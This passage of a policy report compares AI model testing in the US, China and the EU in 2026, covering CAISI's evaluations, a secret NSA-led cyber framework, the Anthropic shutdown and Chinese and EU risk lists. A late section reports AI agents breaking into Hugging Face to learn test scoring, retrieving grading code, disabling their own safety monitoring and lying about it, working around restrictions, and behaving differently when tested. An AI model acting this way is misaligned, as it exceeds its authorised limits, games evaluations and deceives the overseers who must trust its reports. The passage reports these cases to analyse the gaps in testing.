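| Months behind the frontier | V4 Pro, with similar dating for GLM-5.2 | None listed; American models set the frontier |
| Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking | None listed; used for comparison |

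CAISI can publish tests of Chinese models more easily because it needs no permission to test open-weight ones, while an American company may share an unreleased model only if the results stay private. Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. It had published three reports on Chinese models by then, so most of its work was not public.

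An article in Just Security argues that the imbalance is the reverse. American developers publish extensive test results of their own and Chinese developers don't, and until 2026 UK AISI had published assessments only of American systems. This is a fair point about what the world knows of the two countries' models, but it is less persuasive as a defense of CAISI. A company's account of its own product can't replace a government test, and Americans can't learn what their own government found from Britain's reports.

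In their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained the most serious kind of control over a target, while the American models did so for about 20 flaws on average. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the overall scores on that test as 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the unnamed American models.

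CAISI publicly named only the Chinese model in this comparison, although six days earlier it had named the American models in its GLM-5.2 assessment. The highest score there on the same test was 57.2%, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so the unnamed models were probably stronger than any of the named ones. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions, to measure their full ability. Even so, a model that is "behind" on a hacking test is less useful to an attacker, so the most dangerous models in the comparison were the unnamed American ones.

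## American testing in 2026: cyber first, results withheld

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its new model, Mythos Preview, to about 40 organizations because the model's hacking skills were potentially dangerous. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, was reportedly one of them (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

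The model alarmed senior officials who had paid little attention to AI testing before. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, took the concern seriously and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. Axios relied largely on unnamed sources, but the president's June order on testing, which gave the Treasury a leading role, fits their account.

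Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". Even so, another part of the government was reportedly using Anthropic's best model.

### A director replaced within days

That month the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Accounts differ on what happened in between.

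Mitchell reports that the department picked Fall while Burns was still "onboarding", and that an official thanked Burns and said the department was moving in a different direction. Her story originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, but a correction removed this. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that Burns had to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The Hill, as cited in PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, reports that the White House pushed him out over those ties four days after he started.

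Burns had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and CAISI tests both companies' models, but none of these accounts mentions his time at OpenAI as a problem. Anthropic was his more recent employer, and a government could reasonably hesitate to let a company's recent employee run the tests of its models. That might explain the difference, but the dispute with Anthropic seems a more likely explanation. If so, officials were choosing a director partly by which company they were quarreling with, a variant of what Rovner calls manipulation by appointment. This could also shrink the pool of later candidates, because many people who know how to test frontier models learned it at a few companies.

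### More than 40 tests and five known reports

Fall's center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5. NIST explained in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. The priorities of 2025 thus became part of the agreements that give CAISI access to models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see everything the models can do. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

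NIST also announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. By that date, CAISI and its predecessor had published five known reports about particular models: two on joint tests with Britain, from before the renaming, and three on Chinese models. If all five count toward the 40, at least 35 evaluations had no public report.

The published share may be even smaller. NIST's figure seems to refer to tests under its agreements with developers, and CAISI needed no agreement to download a Chinese open-weight model. If so, the published share includes only the two joint tests, or about one evaluation in twenty.

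Most of CAISI's results were already private before anyone told it to stop publishing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

### Order 14409

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to set up a new system for testing frontier models. They only had to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The system has four steps:

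1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations.
2. The NSA director consults other officials and decides how high a model must score to become a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
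4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model early to strengthen their defenses.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and section 3 cannot be used as authority to require a license. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says an earlier draft reportedly set the review window at 90 days.

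Section 3 names only one risk, cyber capability. It doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, loss of control, or bias. A model that excelled at designing pathogens but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered model under the order's wording. Biden's order had required companies to report their test results on four subjects, including biological weapons and self-replication.

Trump had good reason to put hacking first in his June 2026 order, since Mythos had just shown how quickly the danger was growing. CAISI can still test for other risks under the order, and its mandate still includes biosecurity and chemical weapons. But only the cyber benchmark got a deadline, an early-access scheme and the attention of cabinet members. Three days later, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make sure the AI they adopt is "steerable, and controllable". The memorandum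 covers the government's own systems. The Congressional Research Service sees the earlier order as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security.

The NSA has more expertise in hacking than any other American agency, which makes it an obvious choice to run a cyber benchmark. It also has an interest in the outcome, because it breaks into foreign networks and has its own uses for a model that hacks well. Its director sets the threshold using secret tests, so outsiders can't check whether two equally capable models get the same treatment. The Congressional Research Service points out that developers may decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

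### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. The report relied on unnamed sources, whose account Gizmodo relayed. They described a pause while agencies carried out the new order, and named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials behind it. CAISI would continue testing and share its results inside the government. Some officials reportedly thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. A White House spokeswoman, speaking on the record, said only that numerous agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

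The reported reason was concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The security case for secrecy is strong when a report describes a working jailbreak or an unfixed flaw. A general ranking is less sensitive, though an attacker could still use it to identify the model most worth stealing.

But five weeks later CAISI published such a ranking in its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which listed American models by name with their scores on a hacking test. The Kimi K3 assessment that followed did not name the American models. The two reports don't show what rule, if any, officials used to decide which results were too dangerous to publish.

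Either the pause ended in July or it never fully applied to Chinese models. The Associated Press's statement in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research" was too broad. By early December, NIST also listed two new documents from the center, neither of them a test of a particular model: a set of practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, and a draft on how to measure "uplift", the extra help a person gets from an AI system.

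CAISI had published no report mainly about an American model since its renaming in June 2025, so the pause also did not interrupt a series of such reports. It may have prevented the first one, but only the center's staff would know.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on June 26 to object. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's experts have earned the trust of the leading companies (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's role and wanted the agency to work with CAISI. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which leaves room for withholding dangerous details.

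The publications Budd cited as useful were all about Chinese models, including a report on security flaws in DeepSeek's. CAISI kept publishing such work, so the administration could meet much of his request without releasing anything about the American models his constituents are more likely to use.

### The Anthropic shutdown

On June 12, the Commerce Department, led by Secretary Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employs, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to comply. NDTV describes the block as temporary.

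The reasons reported for it vary. Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak the safeguards, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The same article cites a Wall Street Journal report that concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had prompted the government's letter. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had made Mythos available to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party (*They screwed us*, 2026). An unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking also blamed poor communication, saying the two sides "just speak in different languages".

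These reasons could all be true, and a serious jailbreak in a model that is strong at hacking would justify fast action. But the government published no test that would let outsiders judge how serious the jailbreak was, or whether it worked on comparable models from other companies. CAISI had found in its own studies that some jailbreaks get past American safeguards, so one working jailbreak does not show that this model was unusually unsafe.

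The shutdown also made the voluntary system look less voluntary. Ten days after Trump ruled out using section 3 of his order to require licenses, Lutnick used a separate power, export control, in a way that Axios said had the effect of a licensing regime. A developer deciding whether to show the NSA an unreleased model would now have to consider what else the government might do with the results. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine how the episode affects companies' willingness to comply.

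### A framework that only some companies have read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. The White House announced this on August 3 but withheld the document, the testing metrics and the start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The White House also would not say who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Two days later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers were criticizing the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

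The order gives little support for this much secrecy. It calls for a classified benchmark but doesn't describe the framework as classified. The NSA has good reason to hide its test questions, because a developer could train a model on them. It has less reason to hide the rules about who may apply for a review, how long the review takes, who sees the results and how a company can challenge a decision, since it could publish those without revealing any test questions.

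The secrecy may also favor large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big developers had read the rules while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A small company that doesn't know the rules can't plan a release around them. The scheme also works poorly for open-weight models, because a developer can't limit weights to trusted partners after publishing them. Stan reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework.

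Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies for the records, Hale (2026) reported on September 3 in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The White House science office soon released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) reports learning little from them except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that the secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

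The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. But in early November, Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The lawsuit has not shown that officials abused the framework, and most of what the public knows about its contents still comes from the June order.

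### A small center moves closer to the president

Fall resigned on July 20, after about three months. The administration gave no reason. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment "was always intended to be temporary", but in its April statement the department had called Fall the center's "next Director" and had not mentioned a short stay. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

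It had still not done so in November, when the Associated Press reported on the center in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center's allocation was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, and some of its staff had left. According to PYMNTS, it was also missing from the list of agencies behind Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Trump's June order probably explains the omission, since it had assigned such a clearinghouse to the Treasury and the security agencies.

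The center got its third name in the autumn, after Trump ordered the executive branch in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that the order kept the existing legal definition of AI for the new term. The center's mandate didn't change much either. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still carries Lutnick's 2025 list of "demonstrable risks". The page also gives the center the lead on unclassified evaluations, while the NSA's benchmark is classified.

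In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles. None of the four runs a laboratory that tests AI models, and one comes from the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Trump's announcement did not mention any power over test results.

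The center's chain of command is less clear. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry.

Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more attention and money. It needs both, since it has $10 million a year and no permanent director, and its tests can't protect anyone if nobody in power reads the results. The center's formal independence inside the Commerce Department didn't prevent the loss of two directors or the June pause. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which is useful backing but comes from a company whose models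 the center tests.

The arrangement's informality is a problem because it lets the White House influence a report without leaving a record. A published reporting line would show who can ask for a test, who sees the draft and who can stop its release. Staff who have seen two directors leave may also do what they think the White House wants without an explicit order.

### What a hacking benchmark would have caught

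Companies disclosed several incidents between July and October in which AI agents exceeded their limits. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the White House finished its framework only weeks after rogue agents breached companies.

In the largest of these incidents, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. On July 19, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings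 and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

On October 20, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

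A cyber benchmark would probably have shown that the strongest OpenAI models could break into a company's systems. UK AISI and CAISI reported that by July, four publicly released American or other closed models had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven out of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

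The benchmark would not have shown whether the agents would attack a target that nobody had given them, because testers tell the model to attack in the simulation and score how far it gets. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks "when directed to do so". An agent that would leave the test to look for the scoring rules could get the same score as one that would stay inside it. A score averaged over separate attempts also would not measure what hundreds of agents might do together.

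The other incidents required much less hacking skill. Filling in a police department's web form takes almost none, and Haiku 4.5 would be very unlikely to reach a threshold meant for frontier hackers. In the monitoring cases, the agents misread their instructions. To find such behavior, a tester would have to give an agent an ordinary task, put an obstacle in its way, and watch whether it stops, works around it, or lies about what it did.

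Cyber scores are still useful because they indicate how much damage an agent could do if it ignored its limits. A model that is bad at hacking will usually fail if it tries to leave a test environment. Developers could use the scores to decide how strongly to isolate a model, but the June order uses them to arrange early access for the government and defenders. The government's review may also come too late. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, and the government gets a model at most 30 days before the developer shares it with partners. Running more cyber tests without better isolation would create more chances for the same accident.

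Tests for loss of control might have missed these incidents too, because some models behave better when they recognize a test. But such tests do reveal some relevant behavior, as UK AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra did. The NSA may be running similar tests under the secret framework, but the order doesn't call for them.

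## Risk lists written into rules in China and the European Union

China and the European Union both publish the risks they expect AI developers to test for, while the White House has kept most of its 2026 testing framework secret. China's list begins with political content, and a company has to reach a fixed score on it. The EU's list begins with weapons of mass destruction, and each company decides how much risk is acceptable.

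### China's 31 risks

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and six other agencies issued rules for generative AI services. A company that files a service with the authorities also submits a safety assessment. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), issued in 2024 by TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, explains what the assessment has to cover.

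The national standard that followed, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654; Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. It lists the same 31 risks in the same order and mainly concerns services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography | 50 |
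| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copying protected work, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to mental health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

"Core socialist values" are the Communist Party's official national ideals. In the group of risks named after them, some entries cover content that worries most governments, such as terrorism and ethnic hatred, and others protect the Party's hold on power. The last entry covers any other content that Chinese law prohibits, so officials can extend the list without rewriting the standard.

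### How a company prepares

Suppose a company wants to launch a chatbot in China. Under the two documents, it would prepare roughly like this:

1. It builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it every week. The library has at least 200 keywords for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination.
2. It samples every source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Staff then check at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96% must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98% must be clean.
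3. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and updates them every month.
4. It writes at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer.
5. It puts at least 1,000 of the 2,000 questions to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. People grade one sample and software grades another.
6. It tries at least 300 questions from each of the two smaller banks. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second.
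7. It writes a report with a verdict on every provision. If the company ran the assessment itself, the people responsible for the company, the safety work and the legal review sign the report.

The 2024 document recommends sizes for the question banks and requires the pass rates. The 2025 standard moves most of these figures to an appendix "for reference" but keeps the 90% pass rate in the main text. The procedure is closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming.

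The most unusual part of the Chinese test is its set of questions that the chatbot should answer, on subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot that refuses anything that sounds political would fail this part, so it has to discuss these subjects without producing forbidden content. Unlike the American tests of political bias, the Chinese test does not compare how a model treats two sides.

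The standard also applies the 90% rule to the model's output before any other processing, so the company can't rely on a filter to catch bad answers before they reach the user. This gives developers a reason to train the Party's preferences into the model, where they remain when someone abroad downloads it. That may partly explain why CAISI found Party narratives in DeepSeek's models when it ran them without added filters.

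### What the pass rates allow

A model can pass overall while failing every question on one subject. If a company writes exactly 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 on age discrimination, those 50 make up 2.5% of the bank. A model that failed all of them and passed everything else would score about 97.5%, above the 90% it needs.

The refusal test is stricter but has the same weakness. If 20 of the 500 questions concern age discrimination and the chatbot answers all of them but refuses the rest, its refusal rate is 96%, and it would usually pass on a random sample of 300 questions. A chatbot that failed every question on separatism could also pass for the same reason, though a company would be unwise to rely on this.

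The company may also write its own questions and grade its own answers, so it can make the test easier without breaking a rule. It can hire an outside assessor, but it doesn't have to. In *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, questions how closely Chinese companies will follow the standards while rushing to release new models.

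### Weapons and loss of control in Chinese guidance

The 31 risks don't include help with chemical or biological weapons, or a model that escapes its developer's control. TC260-003 mentions both in one sentence, which tells companies to be cautious about AI that can deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But TC260 attached no questions or pass rate to that sentence, and the 2025 standard leaves it out. A company might include a question about nerve gas under terrorism or prohibited content, but nothing requires it to.

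These dangers got much more attention in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. It was released on September 15, 2025, a year after the first version, according to the CAC's announcement (translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that it covers nearly thirty risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures.

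The framework warns that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and recommends that developers keep sensitive material in these fields out of training data. To prevent loss of control, it calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages and suggests "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. It also contains the Chinese government's first authoritative discussion of the dangers of open-weight models, which criminals could retrain for their own purposes. The only remedy it proposes is for developers to do more to assess how flaws spread from one model to others.

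The framework is not binding. It encourages China to build a safety assessment system, and Chinese developers can test whether their models help with bioweapons, but it doesn't require them to do so before launching a chatbot.

In China, though, guidance can quickly become binding rules. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labeling AI-made content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after the second framework, TC260 invited organizations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States would turn NIST's into rules. They also think political content will remain the first priority, since it has driven China's binding AI rules so far.

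China Daily (2025) reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory sees a "major leap" in the framework's main aim, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. That is a fair description of the text, but a Chinese developer preparing to launch a chatbot still has to write at least 50 questions about harming the national image and isn't required to write any about loss of control.

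### The European list shrinks from six risks to four

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the usual threshold in Biden's order. The Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. Companies don't have to sign it, but according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), those that decline must prove their compliance another way and may face closer scrutiny.

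According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, the first draft named six systemic risks: cyber offense, CBRN weapons, loss of control, the use of models to automate AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The third draft, from March 11, 2025, kept only four as compulsory: CBRN, cyber offense, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation".

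*Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) reports that this draft moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one, alongside privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material, the environment and democratic processes. The drafters also renamed this second category from "additional" to "optional". Automated AI research lost its separate entry too, although the final code mentions, under loss of control, models that create or improve other models.

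The draft came out less than a month after Britain removed bias from its institute's agenda, and in the same month that the American institute dropped "AI fairness" from its agreement with research partners. There is no evidence that the three decisions were coordinated, and the European drafters gave their own reasons.

### The argument over discrimination

One reason was the AI Act's legal definition of a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Much weaker models also discriminate, so discrimination doesn't fit this definition easily, just as it doesn't fit the British institute's criteria.

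The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) calls this reading too narrow. The law's explanatory text lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk, and says such risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A mildly biased model that thousands of companies build on could affect far more people than a strongly biased one that few use.

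The Center also cites research on how models treat speakers of African American English. Larger models understood the dialect better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. If current models behave the same way, at least this kind of discrimination gets worse as capabilities improve, and it would meet the drafters' own test. One line of research on older models isn't enough to settle whether current models do, but it is a good reason to test them.

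The drafters also argued that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". This resembles the British minister's argument that other programs were dealing with bias, and it has the same weakness. Most of the AI Act's rules on fundamental rights apply to finished products, not to the models inside them. A firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model may have to check the tool for bias, but it usually can't retrain the model. The EU's Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

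Critics suspected that industry had more influence than the legal arguments. Lazaro Cabrera and her coauthors, two of whom belonged to the drafting groups, wrote that the process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". Their evidence is a remark at a workshop in March 2025, where a participant spoke of reducing the demands on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The workshop's rules prevented them from naming the speaker. The remark shows that someone involved was thinking about the burden on companies, but it doesn't show who persuaded the drafters.

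The model-sharing platform Hugging Face also objected to the shorter list, arguing in *EU AI Act* that the selected risks would shut out smaller developers and researchers. It hoped regular updates would let companies focus on more immediate concerns and spend less effort predicting the technology years ahead. Like the rights groups, it thought the list gave too much weight to distant dangers. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, have made at least two of the four compulsory risks look much less distant.

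### What a signatory has to do

The European Commission (2025) published the final code on July 10, 2025, with the same four compulsory risks. For each one, a company defines measurable risk levels based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It then tests the model and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company can't release the model until it has reduced the risk.

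The code doesn't set a number of test questions or a pass rate. It lists red-teaming as one suitable method among several and requires some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behavior. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. They must also reduce the chance that a model recognizes a test and deliberately does badly. Under the code, 20 working days is a suitable period for most evaluations. A company must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody suitable.

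The code's requirements on discrimination are weaker, but companies can't ignore it completely. According to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the code, signatories also have to follow a set process for finding other systemic risks. They list possible risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy and the environment, and then examine each one, partly by asking whether it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. If a company decides that discrimination isn't, it doesn't have to test for it under the code. Two companies could reach opposite conclusions about very similar models and both comply.

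The Commission can influence these decisions without amending the text. When companies compile their lists, they must consider relevant information from its AI Office, which oversees the most advanced models. A future Commission could use this information to draw companies' attention to discrimination, or to a risk that suited it politically. The code also requires companies to report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, generally within 15 days. So a company that never tested its model for discrimination may still have to report discrimination it causes.

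This table compares what the two texts require:

| Risk | China's GB/T 45654 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden political content | Eight core-values risks, at least 50 questions each | No such category; freedom of expression is an example to consider |
| Discrimination | Nine risks, at least 50 questions each | An example to consider |
| Privacy | At least 20 questions each on privacy and personal information | An example to consider |
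| CBRN weapons | No required test; covered in guidance | Always assessed |
| Loss of control | No required test; covered in guidance | Always assessed |
| Help with cyberattacks | Not among the 31 risks | Always assessed |
| Manipulation | "False and harmful information" is one of the core-values risks | Always assessed |
| Who sets the limit | The standard | The company, which has to justify it to the AI Office |

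A Chinese chatbot company therefore has a firmer duty to test for sex discrimination than a European signatory does. But the Chinese company can meet that duty with questions it wrote itself, and the standard has no provision on publishing the results. A European signatory must publish a summary of its findings only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### Enforcement in Europe

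The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them at first. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) said enforcement would start in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones. On that timetable, the Office can now act against a developer that skips one of the four compulsory risks for a new model and has no other way to show that it complies with the law.

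The AI Office may not have enough staff to examine models often. When the code came out, the experts who led work on its safety chapter called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and for 200 people to work on the AI Act overall. They wrote that the Office's staff were excellent but spent their time on urgent deadlines, leaving nobody assigned to follow the frontier of AI development. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. An office in that position would have to choose which models to examine, and readers couldn't tell from the published list of risks how it chose.

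### Who could see the drafts and object

China and the EU both showed outsiders a draft before finalizing their rules. TC260 released a draft of its 2024 requirements for public review in October 2023, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. A draft of the national standard followed in May 2024. The final standard lists the organizations that wrote it, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek, several universities, and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The list includes no advocacy groups.

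China was less open after drafting ended. It issued the standard on April 25, 2025, but didn't post the text until June 30. It also finalized two related standards that April, one on training data and one on labeling that data, and CSET still hadn't found the full text of either by mid-December. The main standard gives only a general rationale, the new cybersecurity risks from generative AI. It doesn't explain why core socialist values come first or why the sentence about deception and biological weapons was removed.

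The European drafters explained their decisions more fully. They summarized their changes and gave their reasons for moving discrimination, so the Center for Democracy & Technology could answer those reasons law by law. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), about 1,000 people and organizations took part in the drafting, including companies, civil society groups and representatives of the member states. They had 19 days to comment on the third draft in writing.

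Some of the discussion was less public. The Commission offered separate workshops to AI companies and to the member states, and its announcement doesn't record what either group argued. A government that wanted discrimination off the compulsory list could have argued for that in a workshop without defending it to voters at home.

The critics had almost four months to object between the third draft and the final code. They published detailed analyses and wrote to the responsible commissioner, but discrimination did not return to the compulsory list.

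## Team B and the Iraq weapons estimate

Most disputes over AI testing are recent, and the records that would settle them are still secret. Two older disputes in American intelligence are easier to judge because many of the records are public and historians can compare the assessments with what the Soviet Union and Iraq actually had. Both concerned a National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies' formal joint judgment on a question. In 1976, critics of the CIA's view of Soviet strength were allowed to run a rival analysis, an early kind of red team. In 2002, the agencies' own analysts wrote a badly mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons while the White House was making its case for war.

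### The complaint about the CIA

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers from industry, science and public life, pushed for a rival analysis. On August 8, 1975, its members met President Gerald Ford to complain about the previous year's estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975), the physicist John Foster, an executive at the defense contractor TRW, objected to the view that a Soviet first strike was unlikely. He said the view might be right, but he thought it gave readers "an unwarranted complacency" because the facts behind it were few and often flimsy.

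Foster criticized the analysis, but he also had a political complaint. Congress used such estimates when it set the budget, and he said it was "like shooting ourselves in the foot" when one contradicted the defense secretary's testimony.

Foster proposed that two teams compete on the most important questions. Henry Kissinger, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, thought that a standing demand for two views would produce stylized disagreement and that nobody outside the government knew enough to do the work. That morning he had told Ford that the board was "overdoing" its complaint a bit but that the estimates could be improved, according to the notes in the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*.

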